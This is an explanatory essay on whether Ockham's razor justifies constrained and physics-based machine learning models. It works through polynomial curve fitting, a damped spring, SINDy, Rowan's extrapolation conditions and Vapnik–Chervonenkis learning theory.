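# The parsimony principle as a justification for constrained and physics-based machine learning models

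## What does the parsimony principle say about choosing a model?

The parsimony principle, also called Ockham's (or Occam's) razor, is the rule that, other things being equal, the simpler of two models or explanations should be preferred. Scientists follow it when they draw a smooth line through scattered measurements, and engineers cite it as a reason for building physics-based machine learning models. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a mathematical function until it matches a body of data. In a physics-based model, the builder also restricts or guides that function with known or assumed physical structure, for example by allowing only equations with few terms, or only functions that conserve energy. The restriction makes the model simpler, and the builder expects the simpler model to predict better. If it does, the reason may instead be that the added physics is correct. Deciding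 between these explanations requires being clear about what "simpler" means and what benefit simplicity is supposed to bring.

The slogan "Don't multiply entities beyond necessity" appears nowhere in the texts of William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347), an English friar and philosopher, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, although the sentiment is his. Krizek (2017), in *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics*, translates a sentence he did write as "It is pointless to do with more what can be done with fewer." For Ockham this was a reason to refrain from positing a thing, but not a reason to deny that it existed. Isaac Newton went further. Near the start of the third book of his *Principia*, he demanded that we admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the phenomena. He labelled this a hypothesis in 1687 and a rule in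 1713, as the successive versions in the University of Pittsburgh's *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi* show. He justified it on the ground that nature is simple, and Biener, in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, takes him to mean simple "by divine decree". Newton applied the rule after calculating how fast the moon would fall if it were at the earth's surface. The answer matched the fall of ordinary bodies, so he assigned both motions to one cause, gravity.

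The modern parsimony principle draws on probability and statistics rather than theology. Sober's (2026) *Ockham's Razor*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, highlights two twentieth-century steps in its development. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations a higher probability before seeing any data. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a formula that estimates how well a model will predict new data. Up to a constant factor, it is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, minus one for each adjustable parameter. Researchers in fields from engineering to sociology now routinely use this formula and its relatives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, such a penalty makes simplicity more than a tiebreaker between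 models that fit equally well, because a simpler model can be chosen even if it fits the data worse.

### Fitting a curve to noisy points

Suppose someone measures a quantity y at various values of x and wants to predict y at new values. The true relation is a cubic, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³, but the person does not know this, and each measurement includes random error, or noise.

A model, for this purpose, is a formula that turns x into a prediction of y. Its parameters are the numbers that the formula leaves open, here the coefficients a to d. Training, or fitting, is the search for the parameter values that bring the predictions closest to the data, usually the values that give the smallest sum of squared errors. The model class is the set of all candidate functions from which training picks one. Straight lines form a model class with two parameters. Cubics form a larger class with four,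 and it includes every straight line, because a cubic with c = d = 0 is a line. So the best-fitting cubic always matches the data at least as closely as the best-fitting line, whatever the data look like, and nobody can choose sensibly between the two classes by closeness of fit alone. (Statisticians often call the whole class "the model", and by "a simpler model" they then mean a smaller class.)

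*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) compares polynomials of different degree, meaning the highest power of x in the formula, fitted to noisy data from a cubic. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so it cannot follow the curve however much data there is. The polynomial of degree 3 can take the right shape and predicts well, even though it does not pass through every point. A polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients, enough to hit any 21 points exactly if they lie at different values of x. It bends to reach each noisy measurement and strays from the true curve in between. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and predicts new cases worse as a result. Judged only on the training data, the degree-20 curve would rank first. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), by the researchers who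 made the original figure, calls such a predictor "terrible". It also reports that a polynomial of degree 1,000, with far more coefficients than data points, predicts well again, so a low degree is not the only way to get an accurate curve.

Generalisation is accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data, and extrapolation is accuracy outside the range or conditions of that data. If all the training measurements lie between x = −1 and x = 1, accuracy on fresh measurements in that range is generalisation, and accuracy at x = 2 is extrapolation. A small error in a coefficient can have little effect inside the range and a huge effect outside it. If training gets the coefficient of x²⁰ wrong by one millionth, the prediction shifts by one millionth at x = 1 but by about 1 at x = 2, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The same error in the coefficient of x³ shifts the prediction at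 x = 2 by only eight millionths. A low-degree polynomial can also extrapolate badly. A cubic is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a line can generalise very well there and still be badly wrong a little further along.

### A mass on a spring

Physics-based models mostly describe things that move, and a mass on a spring with slight friction is about the simplest case. Let x be the distance of the mass from its resting point and v its velocity. In suitable units,

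acceleration = −x − 0.1v.

The term −x is the force of the spring, which pulls the mass toward its resting point and gets stronger as the mass moves further away. The term −0.1v is friction, which opposes the motion. If the mass is released from x = 1, it swings about once every 6.3 units of time, and each swing is about 27 percent smaller than the one before. The energy, ½x² + ½v², falls at the rate 0.1v². Without friction, the energy would stay constant and the mass would swing forever.

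Suppose a researcher does not know this law but has noisy records of position, velocity and acceleration, all from swings that reach no further than x = 1. She wants a formula for the acceleration so that she can calculate the later motion step by step. She could train a model from the class αx + βv, which has two parameters and contains the true law at α = −1 and β = −0.1. She could allow every polynomial in x and v up to the third degree, a class with ten coefficients, eight of which training would have to bring close to zero. Or she could use a neural network, a function that combines many simple adjustable units and may have thousands of parameters. With enough data, all of these could generalise well to other swings of the same size. Releasing the mass from x = 3 would require extrapolation, and the models' predictions might then differ greatly.

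Her model class can also be too small. If she allows only αx, she leaves out friction, and her predicted swing never dies down. After about 14 units of time, it is twice as wide as the real one.

### Two senses of "simpler"

Dubova and her co-authors argue that scientists have used two different ideas of parsimony interchangeably. Under parsimony by constraints, the more parsimonious model is the less flexible one, meaning that it could fit fewer different patterns of data. In their example, a model in which an untested drug has no effect permits one outcome, while a model in which the drug may have any effect, good or bad and of any size, permits every outcome. Under parsimony by components, the more parsimonious model has fewer meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or terms. A linguist who tries to derive all human languages from a handful of grammatical rules is seeking this second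 kind of parsimony, whether or not the rules leave much room for different outcomes.

Models with more components can often fit a wider range of outcomes. In regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, each added input variable brings a weight that training can adjust. In the spring example, going from αx to αx + βv adds a cause, friction, and enlarges the set of motions that the formula can match. Dubova and colleagues note that a model also becomes compatible with more outcomes when scientists are unsure about its components. Climate models contain many disputed hypotheses about how the climate works, so a given model is compatible with many outcomes.

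A model can be complex by components yet parsimonious by constraints when its components are neither adjustable nor uncertain. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of how light and charged matter interact, posits a great many things, yet its predictions are so precise that they leave little room for other results. Similarly, hanging the spring vertically adds a term for gravity to its equation, but that term is a known, fixed number, so the model is no more flexible than before.

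A model with few parameters can also be very flexible. Dubova and colleagues mention a nonlinear formula whose single parameter can be set to produce anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant. This is one reason why the number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity, the flexibility of a model class in fitting arbitrary data.

Physical restrictions can simplify a model in different senses. A short equation has few components and usually little flexibility, while a symmetry mainly reduces flexibility. The spring law, for instance, has a mirror symmetry, meaning that reversing the signs of x and v also reverses the sign of the acceleration. If the researcher imposes that symmetry on her ten-coefficient polynomial, the constant and the three second-degree terms must vanish, leaving six coefficients. If she imposes it on a neural network, the network can represent fewer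 functions, but it may keep all of its thousands of parameters, and the symmetry does not shorten any list of causes.

Counting components also takes judgement. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that the known planets strayed from their calculated orbits, they could have complicated the laws of motion, but instead they posited an unseen planet, Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses the case to show that simplicity of theory and simplicity of the world can conflict, since adding one object kept the laws simple. It is similarly unclear whether to judge the parsimony of the model class or of the one function that training picks from it. The researcher's neural network belongs to a very flexible class, but after training it may compute something very close to −x − 0.1v.

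### Truth, understanding and prediction

People also want different things from simplicity, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

Newton wanted truth, and so does the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds that "simplicity is evidence for truth" and that this is an ultimate principle, one that needs no support from experience. A weaker claim is easier to defend. If cause A alone explains the data, the data give no support to an additional cause B, and it is safer to say nothing about B. "A exists" can never be less probable than "A and B both exist", but no law of probability makes "A exists and B does not" more probable than "A and B both exist". Sober calls the principle of saying nothing about B the razor of silence, and the principle of denying that B exists the razor of denial. An equation that leaves out a term treats that term as zero. Predicting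 the spring's motion from αx alone, for example, treats friction as zero, so the argument for silence does not justify leaving terms out.

Many scientists doubt that the bolder razor is justified in general. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought it useful in physics but dangerous in biology. Earth scientists writing in *Science* in 1994 saw "scant empirical evidence that the world is actually simple". Sober thinks that whether an appeal to parsimony is justified depends on what one already knows about the subject.

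Understanding is a more modest reason to prefer a simple model. A person can keep a model with few components in mind, roughly anticipate its predictions and notice when they are implausible. Doctors sorting casualties at the scene of an accident have used small decision trees for this reason. But simplicity doesn't guarantee understanding, and academic economists have drawn faulty conclusions even from a regression with one variable. An engineer may reasonably give up some accuracy for an equation she can read, but its readability is not evidence that it predicts well.

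The argument for physics-based models relies on parsimony as a guide to prediction, and a simpler model can predict better even if it is false. Suppose our researcher has 20 measurements of the acceleration, spread evenly around a swing of size 1, each with a random error of typical size 0.5. Leaving friction out adds 0.005 to the average squared error of her predictions. If she includes it, she has to estimate its coefficient, and the error in that estimate adds 0.25 divided by the number of measurements, or 0.0125, so the false law predicts better. With 50 measurements the two laws predict equally well, and with 200 the error from estimating friction falls to 0.00125, so the true law predicts better. The error from a simplification also depends on how wrong it is. If friction were three times as strong, leaving it out would add 0.045, and the simpler law would predict worse even with 20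 measurements. For this reason, Dubova and colleagues tie the predictive value of parsimony to the reliability of the assumptions behind it.

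## How is parsimony used to argue for physics-based models?

Builders of physics-based models believe that physics gives them reliable simplifying assumptions. "Physics-informed" means the same thing as "physics-based" in this field, according to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025). In *Parsimony as the ultimate regularizer for physics-informed machine learning* (2022), J. Nathan Kutz and Steven Brunton claim that promoting parsimony does more than prevent overfitting, which is the usual purpose of a regulariser (anything that discourages training from choosing complicated functions). They say it also produces "more physical" models, meaning ones that generalise and take the form of governing equations.

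They name three places where a modeller can build in parsimony. One is the coordinates, the quantities the model uses to describe the system. Suppose someone films the mass on the spring. Each frame contains thousands of pixel values, but the mass's position and velocity are enough to determine every later frame, so a model can use just those two numbers. Another is the governing equation, which may have few terms, as −x − 0.1v does.

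Finally, parsimony can apply to the way a model depends on outside settings. For example, a thin upright strip pressed at its ends stays straight under a light load but bows to one side under a heavier one. Near the critical load, the equation dx/dt = μx − x³ describes the sideways displacement x of a heavily damped strip, where μ measures how far the load exceeds the critical value. When μ is negative, the strip returns to x = 0, and when μ is positive, it settles at √μ or −√μ. This one short equation covers every load near the critical value. Mathematicians call a minimal equation of this kind a normal form. Kutz and Brunton's final example is a neural network that describes a system using a few coordinates whose motion follows a normal form.

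### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind the claim also appears in earlier papers by Kutz, Brunton and their co-workers. It has four steps:

1. A less flexible model fits less of the noise in its training data.
2. Physical systems obey laws with few terms and definite symmetries.
3. Restricting the model class to laws of that kind therefore discards mostly wrong candidates.
4. So the restricted model predicts better than an unrestricted one, above all outside the range of its data.

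The argument that restricting a model reduces the noise it fits does not depend on physics. Liu and Chowdhury (2023) rely on it in *Deep Learning with Physics Priors as Generalized Regularizers*, where they use an approximate physical model to prevent overfitting. They appeal to Vladimir Vapnik's principle of structural risk minimisation, which trades closeness of fit against the capacity of the model class. But this argument cannot justify one restriction over another. If the spring researcher allowed only a constant and a multiple of v², her model would have two coefficients, as many as the true law, and would fit little noise. It would still be useless, because neither term can reproduce a force that reverses when the mass crosses its resting point.

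The choice of restriction has to come from the claim about physical laws. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) state that claim outright in *Discovering governing equations from data*: "most physical systems have only a few relevant terms". Their method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), starts from a long list of candidate terms and looks for a short equation that fits. For the spring, the polynomial with ten possible terms allows 1,024 selections of terms, and only 56 of them have two terms or fewer. If the researcher also imposes the mirror symmetry, 22 remain, including the right one. But if the spring became stiffer as it stretched, the law would need a third term, in x³, and the two-term limit would exclude it.

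Brunton and colleagues support the claim about extrapolation with a comparison from astronomy. Johannes Kepler fitted elliptical orbits to the best planetary data of his time, and Newton later found the dynamics that produce them. Engineers could use Newton's laws, but not Kepler's ellipses alone, to land a spacecraft on the moon. Kutz repeated the comparison in a 2021 lecture. In the slides, *Deep learning for the Discovery of Parsimonious Physics Models*, he measures parsimony by the number of terms and dimensions.

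The example supports parsimony less than it seems to. An ellipse is a simple curve, and for a single body moving around the sun, Newton's law also permits parabolas and hyperbolas. Kepler's model is therefore the less flexible of the two, yet it extrapolates worse. Newton added a correct account of the forces, which applies more widely. By the standard in *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026), a good explanation should account for many observations as well as use few principles.

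In *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws* (2020), Desai and Strachan argue in the opposite direction, from parsimony to physics. They hypothesise that a learning method required to find parsimonious models will find the underlying laws. They used an evolutionary search to find networks that balance accuracy against parsimony. In one example, the search found a form of Newton's second law, written as a rule for computing motion step by step, which conserved energy and worked equally well backwards in time. This approach still assumes that the laws are simple in terms of the building blocks available to the search, because a search for simple models cannot find them otherwise.

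### Rowan's stricter version

Conor Rowan, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, goes further in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (2026) by assuming that data from physical systems come from differential equations with few terms and no functions nested inside other functions. The ban on nesting is hard to apply strictly, because Rowan's own list of textbook formulas includes one with the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which nests a square inside a root inside a reciprocal.

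Rowan concludes from this assumption that a model can be trusted outside its training region only if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true law and the data determine the parameters uniquely. A straight line fitted to data from a quadratic meets only the second condition, because there is a single best line but no line can reproduce the quadratic. Neural networks tend to fail the second condition. Rowan trained ten networks from different random starting points on noise-free data, and they agreed inside the training region but gave different predictions beyond it.

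Rowan applies these conditions to four kinds of model, which the spring can illustrate:

- An inverse problem starts from a known equation and fits only its coefficients, like the researcher who fits αx + βv.
- SINDy picks terms from a list, such as the ten terms of the polynomial.
- A neural differential equation uses a network for the acceleration and then calculates the motion from it.
- A neural operator skips the equation and learns to go straight from the inputs to the resulting motion.

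According to Rowan, only an inverse problem or SINDy can find the mechanism, so only they could predict the motion after a release from x = 3 when trained on smaller swings. Rowan argues that more data would not help the other methods, because the ability to extrapolate comes from the choice of model class and cannot be learned. Rowan therefore considers it impossible for a large general-purpose model to predict physical systems outside its training data unless someone formulates and solves the governing equation.

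To illustrate the claim, Rowan simulated the steady state of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a mixture separating into two phases. The inverse problem and SINDy predicted well outside the training region. SINDy chose from nine candidate terms, including the four in the true equation. Both neural models predicted poorly there, but the neural operator did better than the neural differential equation, even though the latter has the structure of a physical law. So in this test, building in part of the correct structure did not help.

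Rowan does not prove the general claim, but only argues that a model of the wrong class would have to get "extraordinarily lucky" to be right where it had no training. That overstates the case, because Rowan also counts a model as generalising if its error stays below a chosen threshold in a chosen region. A model of the wrong class can therefore extrapolate some distance, depending on the threshold. For example, the restoring force on a pendulum is proportional to sin x, where x is its angle. The formula x − x³/6 belongs to a different class, but it is within 1 percent of sin x at 1 radian and within about 6 percent at 1.5 radians. At 2 radians it is 27 percent too low.

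Parsimony also plays a smaller role in Rowan's conditions than the conclusion suggests. The model class must contain the true law but does not have to be small, although a small class makes it easier to identify one setting of the parameters from limited data. Rowan even doubts that the usual argument about noise applies to equations whose parameters represent physical processes, since such equations may allow little variety in behaviour even when they include many candidate processes. If Rowan is right, the argument depends mostly on the simplicity of nature and little on the inflexibility of the model.

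### Four kinds of restriction

Modellers can impose physical knowledge as hard or soft constraints. A model cannot violate a hard constraint, because the constraint is part of its structure. A soft constraint is a preference, such as a penalty during training, that the data can override. The last column of the table uses Dubova and colleagues' distinction between parsimony by constraints (limited flexibility) and parsimony by components (few meaningful parts).

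| Restriction | What it limits | Hard or soft | Sense of parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-term equations | The terms that appear in the equation | Hard for the list of candidate terms, soft for the preference for few of them | Components, and usually constraints |
| Built-in symmetries or conservation laws | The functions that the model can represent | Hard | Constraints |
| A known equation as a training penalty | How far the model departs from the equation without paying a price | Soft | Constraints, weakly |
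| Low-dimensional coordinates | The number of variables that describe the system | Hard for a number fixed before training, soft for penalties on the equations in those variables | Components for the variables, and often constraints |

One model can combine a hard constraint with a soft preference for few terms. *A unified sparse optimization framework to learn parsimonious physics-informed models from data* (Champion, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) fits equations to the motion of a mass in two dimensions under forces that derive from a single potential energy function. If each of the two force components is a cubic polynomial, the model has 20 coefficients. The shared energy function is a hard constraint that imposes six exact equations on these coefficients, leaving 14 free. The soft preference then favors models with fewer nonzero coefficients, and the true law needs only six.

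Symmetry can also be encouraged without being built in, as the title of *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) suggests by separating enforcement from promotion. The table lists the built-in form because it shows most clearly that a model can be parsimonious in one sense but not the other. Suppose a network with a million weights represents a system's energy as a function of position and momentum, and a fixed rule calculates the motion so that this energy stays constant whatever values training gives the weights. Like a network with the spring's mirror symmetry built in, this network is parsimonious by constraints but not by components. The constraint does not guarantee accuracy. The spring with friction loses energy on every swing, so this network could never match it, however much data the researcher collected.

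A penalty restricts a model less than a hard constraint does. The modeller adds a term to the training error that grows as the model's predictions deviate further from a known equation. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes physics-informed neural networks, the best-known method of this type, as soft constraints. The network keeps all its components and can still represent the same functions, but training favours those that violate the equation less.

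It is harder to say whether models that use low-dimensional coordinates are parsimonious. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, point out that a law may be short in one set of coordinates and long in another. The planets' paths, for example, became much simpler once astronomers placed the sun at the centre. The paper's method trains a neural network to translate many measurements into a few variables and back, while SINDy looks for a short equation in those variables. The modeller fixes the number of variables in advance. The resulting equation may have few components, but the network can have many weights, so the two together are parsimonious only if those weights aren't counted.

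Parsimony by components also has critics among researchers who want to understand physical systems. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) ties interpretability to knowledge of the mechanism and concludes that it often doesn't require a small number of terms. On that view, a long equation whose terms represent known processes can explain more than a short one whose terms don't.

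### Which evidence can test which step

Researchers can use learning theory, or experiments that vary the noise and the amount of data, to test the claim that a less flexible model fits less noise. If noise is the problem, a correct restriction should help less as the amount of data grows. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses learning theory to defend trading fit for simplicity, but only for predictive accuracy under a stable probability distribution, which excludes most extrapolation. Its argument also concerns the simplicity of model classes rather than single hypotheses, so it gives no reason to trust a short equation over a long one from the same class.

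Simulations of known laws cannot show whether physical laws have few terms. Brunton and colleagues, like Champion, Zheng and colleagues, tested their methods on the Lorenz system, which has three equations with seven terms in total. Rowan used the Allen–Cahn equation, which is also short. In each case, the researchers chose a short law and generated the data from it. Recovering that law shows that a method can find a simple law where one exists, but not how often such laws occur in nature.

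Simulations are better suited to testing whether a restriction discards wrong candidates and keeps the right one, because the researcher already knows which is right. Champion, Zheng and colleagues found that two fitting procedures selected exactly the right terms for the Lorenz system. A third, with a light penalty on the size of the coefficients, kept many small extra terms but predicted about as well. A model can therefore predict well without being the shortest one. It can also predict well without the true law, as in an experiment cited by Posner and colleagues, where models accurately predicted the paths of planets but had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

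Builders of physics-based models care most about whether their models predict well outside the range of the training data, and only predictions there can test this. Even if a physics-based model clearly predicts better there, the reason remains uncertain, because a correct conservation law makes a model both less flexible and more accurate about physics. Separating the two effects requires comparisons with a constraint that is equally tight but physically wrong, or with one that adds correct physics without making the model less flexible. Theory can help with the approach that penalizes violations of a physical equation. *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear equations that the penalty can speed up learning, by an amount that depends on how far the true function violates the equation.

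## Why might a more restricted set of models generalise better?

The claim that a less flexible model fits less noise rests on a theorem in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the central result in 1971. It assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed source and that new cases come from the same source, but it assumes nothing about the laws behind the data.

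### Training error and true error

The theory is easiest to follow when a prediction can only be right or wrong. Suppose the researcher with the mass on the spring counts a prediction as wrong if it misses the measured acceleration by more than a tolerance she sets in advance. The training error of a formula is the share of her measurements that it predicts wrongly. Its true error is the probability that it wrongly predicts a new measurement from the same source. She wants a low true error but can only calculate the training error.

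If a modeller picks a single formula before seeing any data, its training error is a good guide to its error on new data. Each measurement is like tossing a biased coin, and over many tosses the share of heads settles near the coin's bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, with m examples, the probability that the two errors differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 1,000 examples, they are within 0.043 of each other at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the formula.

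Training error is no longer a reliable guide to true error once the data influence the choice of formula. Suppose ten cases are each labelled "yes" or "no" by tossing a fair coin, so every rule for predicting the label has a true error of 50 percent. A rule fixed in advance has one chance in 1,024 of matching all ten labels. But there are only 1,024 ways to label ten cases, so a class with one rule for each possible labelling always contains a rule that matches perfectly. Training will pick that rule, and its training error of zero is no evidence that it can predict new labels.

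### A bound for every function at once

The remedy is to demand that the training error be close to the true error for all the functions in the class simultaneously. Then it no longer matters which of them training picks. If the class has N functions, the probability that at least one of them has a misleading training error is at most N times the probability for a single function. Setting N × 2e^(−2mε²) equal to an acceptable failure probability d, and solving for ε, gives the largest gap between the two errors for any function in the class:

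ε = √((ln N + ln(2/d)) / (2m)).

With 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, the gap between training error and true error is at most about 0.07 for a set of 2^10 functions, 0.19 for 2^100 and 0.59 for 2^1000. The last bound is useless, because even a function with no training errors is only guaranteed a true error rate of at most 0.59, and random guessing between two labels has an error rate of 0.5.

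When the bound holds, the function with the lowest training error is also nearly the best in the class. Its true error exceeds that of the best function by at most twice the gap the bound allows between training and true error, because training error may understate the chosen function's true error and overstate the best one's. Princeton University's *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* defines successful learning as coming close to the best available function, without assuming that any function in the class is perfect.

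The spring example shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the researcher's computer rounds every coefficient to one of 1,024 values, one of which is zero. Each of her model classes then contains a finite number of functions, so the formula applies directly.

| What training may adjust | Number of functions | Largest gap with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| αx | 2^10 | 0.07 |
| αx + βv | 2^20 | 0.09 |
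| At most two of the ten polynomial terms, chosen by training | about 47 million | 0.10 |
| The six terms that obey the mirror symmetry | 2^60 | 0.15 |
| All ten terms | 2^100 | 0.19 |
| A network with 100 weights | at most 2^1000 | 0.59 |

Letting the data choose the two terms widens the gap only slightly compared with knowing them beforehand, because the choice multiplies the number of functions by only about 45 and the formula depends on the logarithm of that number. This favours methods such as SINDy, which choose their terms from the data. With the full polynomial, the researcher would need about 4,200 measurements to match the gap that αx + βv gives with 1,000.

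### Measuring capacity without counting parameters

Without rounding, a coefficient can take infinitely many values, so N is infinite and the formula gives no bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the ways a class of functions can label a finite set of cases. A class shatters a set of cases if its functions can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of the set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest set.

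Some classification rules draw a straight line across a plane and label everything on one side "yes". For three points that do not lie in a row, these rules can produce all eight possible labellings. No set of four points can be labelled in all sixteen possible ways. If one point lies inside, or on the edge of, the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of this class of rules is therefore 3.

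The gap between training error and true error can be bounded for all functions in a model class together if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed to keep this gap below ε, with failure probability d, grows in proportion to the VC dimension plus ln(1/d), divided by ε², so halving the gap takes about four times as much data. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. With 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.14 for a VC dimension of 2 and 0.26 for a VC dimension of 10.

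For models that add up fixed terms with adjustable weights, the VC dimension equals the number of weights. All the polynomials for the spring are of this kind, so counting their coefficients is a sound way to measure their capacity.

A model class with few parameters is not always a restricted one. The standard counterexample is a classifier with one adjustable parameter, α, that labels a point x "yes" where sin(αx) is positive and "no" where it is negative. If the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are labelled yes, no, yes, then α = 101π fits them, since the sines of 10.1π and 0.101π are positive and the sine of 1.01π is negative. Any labelling of these points can be fitted by starting with 1, adding 10 if the first point is a "no", 100 if the second is and 1,000 if the third is, and multiplying the total by π. The same method extends to any number of points in this sequence, so the class can shatter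 sets of any size. It therefore has infinite VC dimension, and no amount of data makes its training error a reliable guide to its error on new data.

Vapnik concluded from such cases that Occam's razor, understood as a preference for few parameters, "is misleading and perhaps should be discarded" from the statistical theory. Others keep the razor but measure complexity by what a set of models can match. By that measure, the sine family is complex despite its short formula, because it can match anything. This view corresponds to parsimony by constraints, and the theorem does not support parsimony by components where the two favour different models.

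### Approximation error and estimation error

A small gap between training error and true error does not help if every function in the class has a high true error. The true error of the trained function is the sum of the approximation error, which is the true error of the best function in the class, and the estimation error, which is the extra error from picking a worse function because data are limited. Shrinking the class tends to lower the estimation error, but it can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged.

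In the earlier comparison of two spring laws, leaving out friction caused a fixed approximation error, and estimating the friction coefficient caused an estimation error that shrank as data accumulated.

The theory bounds the estimation error for every possible source of data, but it does not bound the approximation error, which depends on whether the class contains a function that suits the problem. A class that contains only αx has the best guarantee in the table above, and that guarantee would be just as good even if the true force depended mainly on velocity.

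### Trading fit against simplicity

A modeller may not know which class to use. Vapnik proposed structural risk minimisation for this case. The modeller arranges several classes in advance, usually from small to large, and calculates the largest possible gap between training error and error on new data for each. The modeller then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and gap, so a function from a larger class must fit the training data better to be chosen.

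Suppose the researcher compares αx, αx + βv and the full ten-term polynomial, and splits the failure probability of 0.05 equally among them. With 1,000 measurements the gaps are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.19. If the lowest training errors in the three classes are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10, adding the gaps gives about 0.28, 0.22 and 0.29, and the method picks the law with two terms. With 100,000 measurements the gaps are ten times smaller. If the training errors stay the same, the sums are about 0.21, 0.13 and 0.12, and the method picks the polynomial. That would be reasonable, because a difference in fit that persists over 100,000 measurements is unlikely to be noise. The spring might, for instance, get stiffer as it stretches.

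Akaike's criterion also trades fit against the number of parameters, but its penalty has a different origin. An extra parameter fits some of the noise in the training data. On average, this lowers the sum of squared errors on those data by the variance of the noise and raises the sum on a new data set of the same size by the same amount. The parameter is therefore worth adding only if it lowers the training sum by more than twice the variance.

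In the spring example with a typical measurement error of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5. Adding friction lowers the training sum by an average of 0.25 because the extra term fits noise, plus 0.005 per measurement because friction is real. With 20 measurements the total is 0.35, below the threshold, so the criterion will usually exclude friction, whereas with 200 the total is 1.25 and the criterion will usually keep it. The average reaches the threshold at 50 measurements, which is also where the true law starts to predict better than the false one.

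Philosophers took up the criterion after Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied it to curve fitting in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Contrary to the traditional view that prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory must settle a curve's form, they argued that the data can support a choice of form through an estimate of how accurately it will predict. John Norton's *Simplicity in Model Selection* (2021) describes this as "quite a revelation" in the philosophy of science.

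According to the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's 2026 paper *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the consensus now is that such criteria cannot explain, for example, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. Akaike's formula also counts parameters, so it would penalise the sine family for only one.

### Does the argument assume that the world is simple?

Norton objects more generally that simplicity only stands in for facts about the subject. On this view, ranking curves from simple to complex helps a scientist only if the ranking happens to match the processes that produced the data. If he is right, preferring simple model classes amounts to assuming that nature is simple, and learning theory cannot justify that assumption.

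Sterkenburg tries to avoid this conclusion with what he calls a means-ends argument. The first version, in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2025), starts with someone who has a prediction problem and some prior knowledge about it, and who wants a method that will probably find nearly the best function in the class that expresses this knowledge. Such a guarantee exists only if the class has finite VC dimension, and it becomes stronger as the VC dimension falls. This person should therefore express their knowledge in as simple a class as they can. The argument does not assume that nature is simple.

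How far a set of models can usefully be restricted depends on prior knowledge. The simplest possible class contains one function and has VC dimension 0, but it leaves nothing to learn. The argument for restricted models justifies the spring researcher in using αx + βv instead of the ten-term polynomial only if she has good reason to think that the force is proportional to distance and the friction to velocity.

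The argument for restricting the set of models does not provide a method that works in all circumstances. The no-free-lunch theorems show that for every learning algorithm there is some source of data on which it does badly while another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg accepts this and claims only a justification relative to assumptions the modeller already holds.

Modellers often know too little to commit to a small class, and the 2026 paper extends the argument to them. It justifies structural risk minimisation on the grounds that the modeller gains a lot if a small class contains a good function and loses little otherwise. Suppose there are a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If a good function lies in the 25th class, the guarantee for structural risk minimisation allows only a little over half as much estimation error as the guarantee for minimising training error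 over the largest class. If the only good functions lie in the 100th class, the guarantee is about 2 percent worse. And if the method picks a function from a small class that fits badly, the gap between training and true error is small for that class, so the modeller can tell that the function really is bad and start again.

This answers Norton better than an appeal to nature's simplicity does, but it compares guarantees, which are upper limits on error, and a tighter limit does not ensure a lower error. Sterkenburg also concedes that no theorem shows that every method with guarantees like these must trade fit for simplicity. He proves that minimising training error alone cannot achieve such guarantees when the VC dimension is infinite. The modeller still chooses the order of the classes, and a poor order makes the lucky case less likely.

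### Small classes of complicated functions

An older and bolder argument is that individual hypotheses with short descriptions deserve more trust. It comes from a 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and three co-authors about algorithms that look for short hypotheses consistent with the data. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson wrote that a related theorem "comes closer than one might have thought possible" to justifying Occam's razor mathematically.

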